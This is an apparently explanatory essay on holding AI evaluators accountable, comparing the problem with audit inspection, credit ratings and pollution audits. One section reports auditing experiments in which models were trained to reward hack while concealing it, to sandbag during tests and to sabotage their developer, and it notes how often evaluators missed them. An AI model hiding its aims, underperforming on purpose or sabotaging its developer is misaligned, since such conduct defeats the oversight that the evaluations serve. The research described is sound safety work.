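OpenAI also found that models from three developers, itself included, could reproduce reference solutions or details of the problem statements from memory. The models had evidently seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted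 its recommendation. The true figure may be higher, because the deeper reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

OpenAI was partly reviewing its own work, and as a developer it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. The audits are still fairly credible because OpenAI twice concluded that it had been wrong and published examples of the faulty problems, which other people can check.

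### Reviewing a test that must stay secret

FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because the questions and answers were available. Evaluators can't always publish theirs. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain instructions for making one, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help criminals. Published questions can also get into the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, so a public replication could spoil the test it was meant to check. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that it was adding private test sets to its index and giving them more weight to prevent gaming. This makes its rankings harder to manipulate, but it also makes it more difficult for outsiders to verify them.

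A trusted reviewer could check much of what the public can't by agreeing to keep the test confidential and then reading the questions, the model's answers and the marking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents, has a third party re-grade a sample of the auditor's records and work out for itself which records the auditor should have excluded. The reviewer should choose the sample, since an evaluator could otherwise hand over its best work. If the model is still available, the reviewer can also rerun some of the tasks. The reviewer could then publish, without revealing any questions, how many answers they re-marked, how often they disagreed with the evaluator and whether the disagreements changed the conclusion.

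The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes a way to share sensitive results. It sorts information about biological tests into material for the public, material for trusted experts and material to keep private. The Forum's members are developers, so an evaluator might reasonably want a say in who counts as trusted. The AAIMES Network suggests that impartial third parties, including its own members, could hold back part of a benchmark and test models on it. If a model does much better on the published questions than on comparable hidden ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

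*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, like developers, have information to protect, and that current methods of secure evaluation do little to protect evaluators' information. An evaluator that runs a secret test on a developer's computers may reveal the questions to the developer, and a reviewer who repeats the test there may reveal them again.

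Readers still have to trust the reviewer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the secrecy of the US government's model evaluations lets people suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or that the evaluators ignored a serious flaw. A reviewer from outside government would make such suspicions less plausible. Adding more reviewers may not help much. *Who Audits Whom* models a panel of auditors and finds that, if they all rely on the same underlying system, adding more of them eventually stops reducing the chance that the whole panel misses a fault.

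### Testing evaluators with planted faults

Replication can show that two evaluators agree, but both might miss the same danger. A proficiency test can reveal a shared miss because the organisers know the right answer in advance. Ordinary laboratories often have to take such tests to keep their accreditation. For AI evaluators, the organisers can train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether the evaluators find it.

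Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found it.

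That is encouraging, but four teams and one model can't establish a dependable success rate. The teams couldn't try again, because they now knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) got round this by giving the same challenge to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent. The most useful tools examined the model's internal workings and searched its training data. An outside evaluator who can only send questions to a model has neither tool, so a poor result in a proficiency test may be due to limited access rather than lack of skill.

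The original experiment tested whether teams could find a fault, but it had no sound models designed to arouse suspicion. A later experiment by the UK's AISI and its collaborators included some, as described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means that a model hides its abilities during a test. The organisers prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits as distractions. After 160 person-hours, the evaluators had classified one model correctly. They had raised false alarms about all three sound models, and the only model they recommended for deployment was sandbagging.

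The organisers then gave the team another 80 person-hours and allowed it to train the models, and it got two of the five right. Guessing would have done slightly better on average. There was only one team, however, and its opponents had designed the models to fool it. Taylor and colleagues think the evaluators would probably have caught the second sandbagging model given time to use their best technique on it. Real evaluators also run out of time, so a proficiency test with a deadline may be more informative than one without.

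Anthropic got a much better result when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an AI agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the agent lost evidence about the other two when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

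The auditor has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, so this tested something close to the company's normal process. It was much easier than AISI's test because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The two results are compatible, since evaluators may be good at catching a model that misbehaves openly but poor at catching one that hides its misbehavior.

If evaluators were tested on models with known hidden behaviours, their scores would depend heavily on which models the organisers chose. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and set an AI investigator on each model. Its average success rate was 51% on the models whose training made the behaviour easiest to find and 22% on those whose training made it hardest. An organiser could therefore make an evaluator look more than twice as good by picking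 easy models. To compare evaluators fairly, organisers would have to give them the same models or equally difficult ones. They would also need new models each time, because evaluators can practise on public ones such as those in AuditBench.

Nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble natural ones. A behaviour that researchers add with a short burst of training may leave obvious traces, which would make the test too easy. Planted faults may also make the test too hard, because nobody is hiding a fault that arises by accident. A good score on planted faults is useful evidence about an evaluator, but a government can't infer from it how likely that evaluator is to catch a dangerous model.

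The test should include plenty of sound models, because dangerous ones may be rare in practice. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research were sabotaged, and their auditors performed as they did in the experiment, only about 1.6% of the work they flagged would really be sabotaged, and the rest would be false alarms. If the test included only faulty models, an evaluator could get a perfect score by condemning every model it saw.

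### Incident reports, early review and withdrawal

An incident report from an evaluator would describe what went wrong in a test, which results it affected and what the evaluator changed. The accidental internet connection in Claude's security tests would be an obvious subject for such a report, since other evaluators could have checked their own test environments for the same mistake. Less dramatic faults are also worth reporting. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis announced that it had adopted a new version of a banking test, which corrected marking errors. It said its updates had raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged, which is what a customer would want to know.

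Incident reporting works only for failures that somebody notices, and it can penalise honesty. An evaluator that reports ten errors may look worse than one that never checks and so reports none. Evaluators might reduce this problem by sharing reports with each other first and publishing them once the errors are fixed, but customers would wait longer to learn that a result was unreliable.

Review before release can begin before an evaluator has seen the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they get access. This makes it harder to change a threshold after seeing an inconvenient score. But if the evaluator's own managers approve the plan, they may share its assumptions, so an outsider should see it too.

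Early review can be expensive and still fail. Three engineers examined every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but a later audit found dozens of serious flaws. Review also takes time, which matters if an evaluator has found something alarming in a model that is about to go on sale. In that case it would be better to publish a warning marked as provisional and finish the review afterwards.

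Withdrawal can apply to a single result or to a whole test. A test with no errors can still become useless. Artificial Analysis dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026, calling it an exceptional test that models had saturated, meaning that their scores were too high to tell them apart. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because of faults in the tasks. The reason for a withdrawal matters to anyone who relied on the old scores, because a saturated test may have been accurate for years, while a faulty one may have been misleading from the start.

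Developers and evaluators made these withdrawals voluntarily. An evaluator embarrassed by an error could leave the result on its website, and a developer could abandon a sound test because its newest model did badly on it. Even a prompt retraction doesn't undo decisions people have already based on the result. OpenAI says that tracking coding ability is an important part of its safety framework, so a fault in a coding benchmark could have affected its judgement of several models. A retraction would be more useful if it listed the decisions that had relied on the withdrawn result, so that the people who made them could reconsider them.

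## How are financial auditors inspected, and how can they appeal?

Until 2002 American accounting firms also relied on largely voluntary checks. Their professional body ran a scheme in which the big firms reviewed one another's quality controls, an arrangement close to Hurwicz's circle of guards. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and passed it. That December, Andersen's client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt after admitting it had overstated its profits for several years.

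Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. If Andersen's partners had refused to approve the accounts, they would have risked losing both fees. The audit fee alone was a good reason to keep Enron happy, so these figures don't prove that the consulting work caused the audit failure. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients.

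The US Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. To do this work, a firm must register with the PCAOB and agree to provide documents and testimony on request. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. Companies still pay their own auditors, just as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies.

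### How an inspection works

Under the U.S. Code, the PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The firms inspected every year include the six largest and some mid-sized ones.

Inspectors look at only some of a firm's audits. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, they choose some at random and others because the risk of error seems high. They then concentrate on the parts of each audit that are complex or have caused problems before. The firm has no say in the choice. If it knew which audits the inspectors would open, it could tidy those files and leave the rest alone.

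The inspectors read the auditors' record of what they checked, called the working papers, and interview the people who did the audit. Suppose a client valued a struggling subsidiary at $200 million, and the auditors accepted the sales forecast behind that figure without testing it. An inspector would discuss this with the audit firm and look at any further records it produced. If the problem remained, the inspector would describe it on a comment form, and the firm could reply in writing.

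The firm later receives a draft report and has 30 days to respond. The board can revise the draft, ask for more inspection work or leave the findings as they are. It removes any confidential material from the firm's response and attaches the rest to the final report.

Part I.A of the report contains the most serious findings, which concern audits where the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's standards and rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules. The report identifies each audited company only by a letter and usually an industry, so investors can't tell whether they own shares in "Issuer A".

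Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises audits or decides partners' pay. The PCAOB keeps each criticism secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm corrects the problem to the board's satisfaction in that time. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published further portions of two earlier reports because the problems remained after the deadline.

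Firms therefore have a strong reason to fix their faults quickly. The drawback is that companies that hire a firm during those 12 months don't know what the inspectors found. A grace period that long would be harder to justify for an AI evaluator, because a developer might release several models in that time and a fault in the evaluator's methods could affect the results for all of them.

### Why a deficient audit doesn't mean wrong accounts

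The usual measure of a firm's performance is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms. The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
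|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Smaller firms often do badly in inspections too. Across all the firms it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

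A Part I.A finding concerns the auditor's evidence, so BDO's 86% in 2023 doesn't mean that 86% of its clients published false accounts. In the example above, the subsidiary may have been worth $200 million even though nobody checked. Inspectors often can't find out, because they see the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's books or managers. The PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG, which placed eight of 64 audits in Part I.A, says that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were materially wrong.

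Readers also can't apply the deficiency rate to all of a firm's audits. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate among the others may be lower. But they examine only parts of each audit, so they may also miss deficiencies in the ones they pass. The numbers are also small. KPMG's 13% is eight audits and EY's 5% is three, so the difference could easily be luck. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) cautions against treating inspection findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center represents the audit industry and has an obvious interest in this view, but the PCAOB gives much the same warning.

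A reviewer who reads an AI evaluator's files without rerunning the test is in much the same position as an audit inspector, so any error rate from such reviews would need the same warnings.

### Contesting a finding

A firm that disagrees with the final report has 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The firm must already have objected to the finding in writing at the draft stage, unless the finding is new. Under the procedure the SEC (2010) adopted, the disputed passage normally stays out of the published report while the SEC considers the request. The SEC has 30 days to decide whether to take the case. If it does, the PCAOB has 15 days to respond, and the SEC should decide within 75 days of accepting the case, though it can extend that deadline for good cause.

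The SEC considers whether the finding was "arbitrary and capricious" or inconsistent with the purposes of the Act. It does not inspect the audit again, so a firm can't win just by showing that another inspector might have been more lenient. Under the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Interim Commission review of PCAOB inspection reports*, the SEC's decision normally stays secret and the courts can't review it.

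The secrecy makes it hard to know how often audit firms win. In *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors, inferred from a change in a redaction label that one firm, Mancera, had probably won. The PCAOB had reissued a December 2025 report on Mancera, and the new label on the redacted passage no longer described the SEC's review as pending. King & Spalding advised other audit firms to ask the SEC to remove even the mention of a redaction, so that readers would not know there had been another finding.

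A firm that wins its appeal has a fair reason to want the appeal kept confidential, since clients may otherwise ask about a criticism that the SEC rejected. But outsiders could not then tell a clean inspection from a successful appeal. An appeals panel for AI evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings it overturned and why, while withholding confidential details.

### From charges to the courts

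A finding in an inspection report is not a punishment. If inspectors suspect serious misconduct, they can refer the matter to the PCAOB's enforcement staff, and a disciplinary case can then go through four stages:

1. The PCAOB brings specific charges, and the firm or accountant defends itself before a hearing officer. The hearing is private unless the board finds good cause to open it and the parties consent.
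2. The board can review the hearing officer's decision. If it imposes a sanction, it must explain what the accused did, which rule this broke and why the sanction is justified.
3. The SEC can review the sanction at the accused's request or on its own initiative. It can cancel or reduce the sanction but can also increase it.
4. The accused can challenge the SEC's decision in a federal court of appeals.

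Sanctions range from a reprimand or extra training to losing the right to audit listed companies. The Act capped a firm's fine at $2 million for an ordinary violation and $15 million for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct, before later adjustments for inflation. Only this more serious conduct can lead to the harshest penalties, including suspensions and bars.

An appeal to the SEC automatically suspends a PCAOB sanction. The PCAOB's *Enforcement Actions* page explains that the board can't publish the sanction until the SEC lifts the suspension. This protects an accountant who turns out to be innocent, but clients may continue to rely on a guilty one for months without warning.

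Courts can therefore review sanctions but not inspection findings. That seems reasonable, since someone who may lose their livelihood has a stronger claim to a court hearing than a firm that disputes criticism in a report. A similar arrangement for AI evaluators could offer quick, inexpensive reviews of criticism and fuller rights for an evaluator facing a ban from some kind of work.

### Preventing conflicts of interest

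Sarbanes-Oxley also tried to remove some of the temptations that Andersen had faced. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* bar an auditor from selling the following services to a listed company that it audits:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and opinions on whether a deal is fair
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or human resources work
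- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can add to the list of banned services. Several of these services would leave auditors reviewing their own work. An auditor that had designed a client's accounting system, for example, would have to judge whether it worked. Auditors can still sell tax advice and other permitted services if the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) approves them in advance. They can also sell consulting to companies they don't audit, which may make them reluctant to offend a possible future client.

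According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must also rotate after five years, though their firm can stay. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, but it ordered a study of whether they should have to.

Under the cooling-off rule, an audit firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or top accountant worked for the firm on the company's audit during the previous year. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the PCAOB to bar its former board members from practising before it for a year.

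### Does inspection improve audits?

Academic studies suggest that inspection improves audits, although they mostly measure this indirectly. Some countries kept PCAOB inspectors out, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from those that refuse in other ways that affect audits, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

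Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) compared changes over time at different audit firms. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later judged more of its clients' controls ineffective. These were clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that the auditors were catching real problems and not just becoming more cautious. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for at least some of the improvement.

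Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies that came under the new system at different times. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after oversight began, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained about 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them. Clients and investors apparently value inspection, but they might do so even if it reassured them without improving audits.

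Inspection may also work by driving out bad auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that those that left tended to be worse auditors than those that stayed. None of these studies measures how many false accounts inspection prevented. For an AI evaluator, the most relevant result is probably the improvement in internal control audits, because the firms changed their work in the area that inspectors had criticised.

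### Leaks and political control

Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and contacts at the PCAOB later supplied more. KPMG staff reworked some of the audit files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

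Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2024) notes that a federal court in New York has since ruled that PCAOB inspection information is not "property". Federal fraud law mainly protects money and property, so the ruling probably makes leaks of this information harder to prosecute. Organisers of proficiency tests for AI evaluators should expect a similar temptation, since a list of the planted faults would be at least as useful to an evaluator as the inspection list was to KPMG.

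The PCAOB is also open to political pressure. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove board members only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that this protection was unconstitutional, because the president could not freely remove the SEC's commissioners either. The Court left the rest of the PCAOB intact, but the SEC could now replace board members at will.

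SEC chairs from both parties have used their influence over appointments to change the PCAOB's leadership. According to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*, Jay Clayton installed five new members in 2017 as terms expired, and Gary Gensler fired the board's chair in 2021. In July 2025, Paul Atkins pushed out the next chair, Erica Williams.

Williams had opposed a plan to abolish the PCAOB. Bramwell (2025), in *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*, reports that a House committee was considering a draft bill to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC. The House passed the proposal as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it, so the PCAOB still exists. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, welcomed a 9.4% budget cut, to $362.1 million, as a first step in refocusing the PCAOB on its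 core mission.

The PCAOB's new chair is Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). By June 2026 he had outlined plans to revamp inspections, and in September the board eased its new quality-control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). Some of these changes may be sensible, but King & Spalding told audit firms in July that "there has never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings successfully.

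### Are the latest results too good?

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing explains the whole drop. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as EY's about once in 6,000 times. If the recent trend had continued, the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

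Kramer suspects that the board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits that this is speculative. He points out that the four reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. EY's report came last and showed the largest improvement, and the PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer has no evidence that any of them intervened for the firm, and neither regulator has said whether the three stepped aside from decisions about it.

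Some evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. The PCAOB's acting chair had already announced better preliminary results in 2025, before Logothetis took office. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, and EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's combined rate had also been low before, at 12% in 2020, and then climbed to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

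The rate more than doubled in two years and then fell by more than two-thirds in three, which makes it hard to treat as a measure of audit quality. Inspectors' choice of audits or their strictness could account for part of these swings. The American fall also contrasts with results elsewhere. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by an international group of audit regulators in which findings rose slightly in 2025.

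Outsiders can't settle the matter because the draft reports and the firms' challenges are confidential. Kramer suggests that the audit committees of the firms' clients ask to see them, which the rules allow, and that Congress make its own inquiries. A simple remedy would be for the PCAOB to publish the number of proposed findings its board drops each year. This wouldn't show whether the board was right to drop them, but a sudden increase would be a reason to look more closely.

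### The British system

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) also inspects a sample of the larger firms' audits, but it grades each one on a four-point scale from good to needing significant improvement. Readers therefore learn more than whether an audit had a serious deficiency, although the sample is again not representative. The FRC publishes a report on each of the largest firms. A firm that contests disciplinary charges can take its case to an independent tribunal. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, a government-commissioned review recommended replacing the FRC with a stronger regulator that had a proper basis in law. Ministers promised a draft bill in 2024 but later shelved it. The FRC therefore still lacks some powers that reformers wanted, including the power to discipline company directors who are not accountants for their part in false accounts.

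## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

British and American inspectors check auditors' work, but the company under audit still pays the auditor. That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even without a bribe, because a strict auditor may lose the client to a less strict rival.

The power to choose the assessor probably matters more than the payment. A learner pays for a driving test, but examiners win no extra business by passing bad drivers, because learners can't pick their examiner. An evaluator is in a much weaker position if its client can dismiss it.

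Letting the assessed party choose which result to publish can bias the published results even when every assessor is honest. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and each independently rates it too high a third of the time, too low a third of the time and correctly otherwise. If the borrower publishes only the highest of the three ratings, the published rating will be too high about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). This is called rating shopping. An AI developer could do the same by commissioning several evaluators and putting only the most favourable result in its system card.

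### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, from AAA for the safest down to C. The largest are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Investors used to pay for corporate bond ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds. S&P did the same in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers, four years after Moody's did. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000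 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, perhaps because issuers shared more information with agencies they were paying. For ordinary corporate bonds, then, the bias was small, and the switch to issuer payment may have improved ratings.

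Mortgage securities were a much worse case. Banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, so that tranche could get an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. Banks then pooled lower tranches from many deals into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and obtained AAA ratings for the top layers of those too. Investors found these securities hard to judge for themselves, and some pension funds could buy only highly rated debt, so banks could hardly sell the securities without a rating.

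In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, his opening statement as chairman of a US Senate investigation, Levin (2010) reported that the top three credit rating agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products. Bankers argued with analysts and sometimes pushed to have those they found difficult removed. In one email, a Merrill Lynch banker accepted Moody's fees on the assumption that the agency would help reach "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. An S&P analyst complained that the agency could have released a new model months earlier if staff hadn't had to "massage" the figures for risky mortgages "to preserve market share".

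S&P also held back a revised CDO model for more than a year, expecting that it would force downgrades of existing securities. When S&P and Moody's strengthened their models for mortgage securities, they applied them to new deals but did not update the old ratings. In July 2007 both agencies began downgrading securities in large numbers. By 2010 they had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007.

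Fees weren't the only cause. The agencies had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, they had too few staff, and lenders had passed along many fraudulent loans. An agency paid by investors could have made some of the same mistakes, but it would have had less reason to leave a better model unused.

There is also some evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* reports that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had picked the most generous agency. But more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so picking a single generous agency can't explain most of the collapse.

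### What the reforms achieved

The US Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. According to the Senate investigation's final report, also titled *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Act required rating agencies to set up internal controls and disclose their methods. It also removed references to credit ratings from federal statutes so that fewer people would have to rely on the ratings. Congress also created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC, whose staff examine each registered agency.

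Issuers continued to pay the rating agencies. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that Congress considered radical reforms to this arrangement but passed the Act without them. Congress instead required the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products, so that issuers couldn't choose, and then to adopt one if it judged this necessary. The SEC's December 2012 report set out three options and recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. One concern was that issuers could still shop for favorable ratings by buying extra ones on top of the assigned one. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but did not create an assignment system.

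The European Union went somewhat further. Since 2011 a single EU regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, has supervised credit rating agencies. A 2013 law requires issuers of complex securities to obtain ratings from two agencies, and issuers of some repackaged products to change agencies after four years. Requiring two ratings prevents issuers from relying on one lenient agency, but they still choose which agencies to hire and can pick the two most lenient.

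American credit ratings did not clearly improve after the Dodd-Frank Act. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the Act and issued more false warnings of default. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. These effects were strongest in industries where Fitch was a weak competitor, so Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to protect. In those industries the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

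The agencies apparently became more cautious without becoming more accurate. The same could happen to AI evaluators if wrongly clearing a system could ruin them but raising a false alarm carried no penalty. However, *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of US state governments became higher and more stable after the Act. The states' recovery from a recession in those years could explain part of the rise.

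Charging investors instead creates a different conflict, since an investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings are biased towards the positions held by the rating agency's clients, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who might notice the bias.

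Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping around for favorable ones, but doubts that ending this would be enough to make ratings accurate. This seems right, because an assessor with no reason to flatter anyone may also have no reason to work hard. A better system would also have to reward accuracy.

### The Gujarat experiment

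The best test of such a system comes from a study of industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Many highly polluting plants in Gujarat must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor is supposed to visit three times, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send a report to the regulator.

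The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

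The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
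| Back-checks | None | 20% of readings, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Late in the second year, they also checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare how honest auditors were in the two groups.

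Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their figures for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were especially suspicious. They reported 93% of plants as compliant, with 73% of all plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the experiment can't fully explain the improvement.

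About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because nearly all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants. Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was prepared to act on them. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time, but it rarely did so for small violations.

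The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency, whoever paid the fee.

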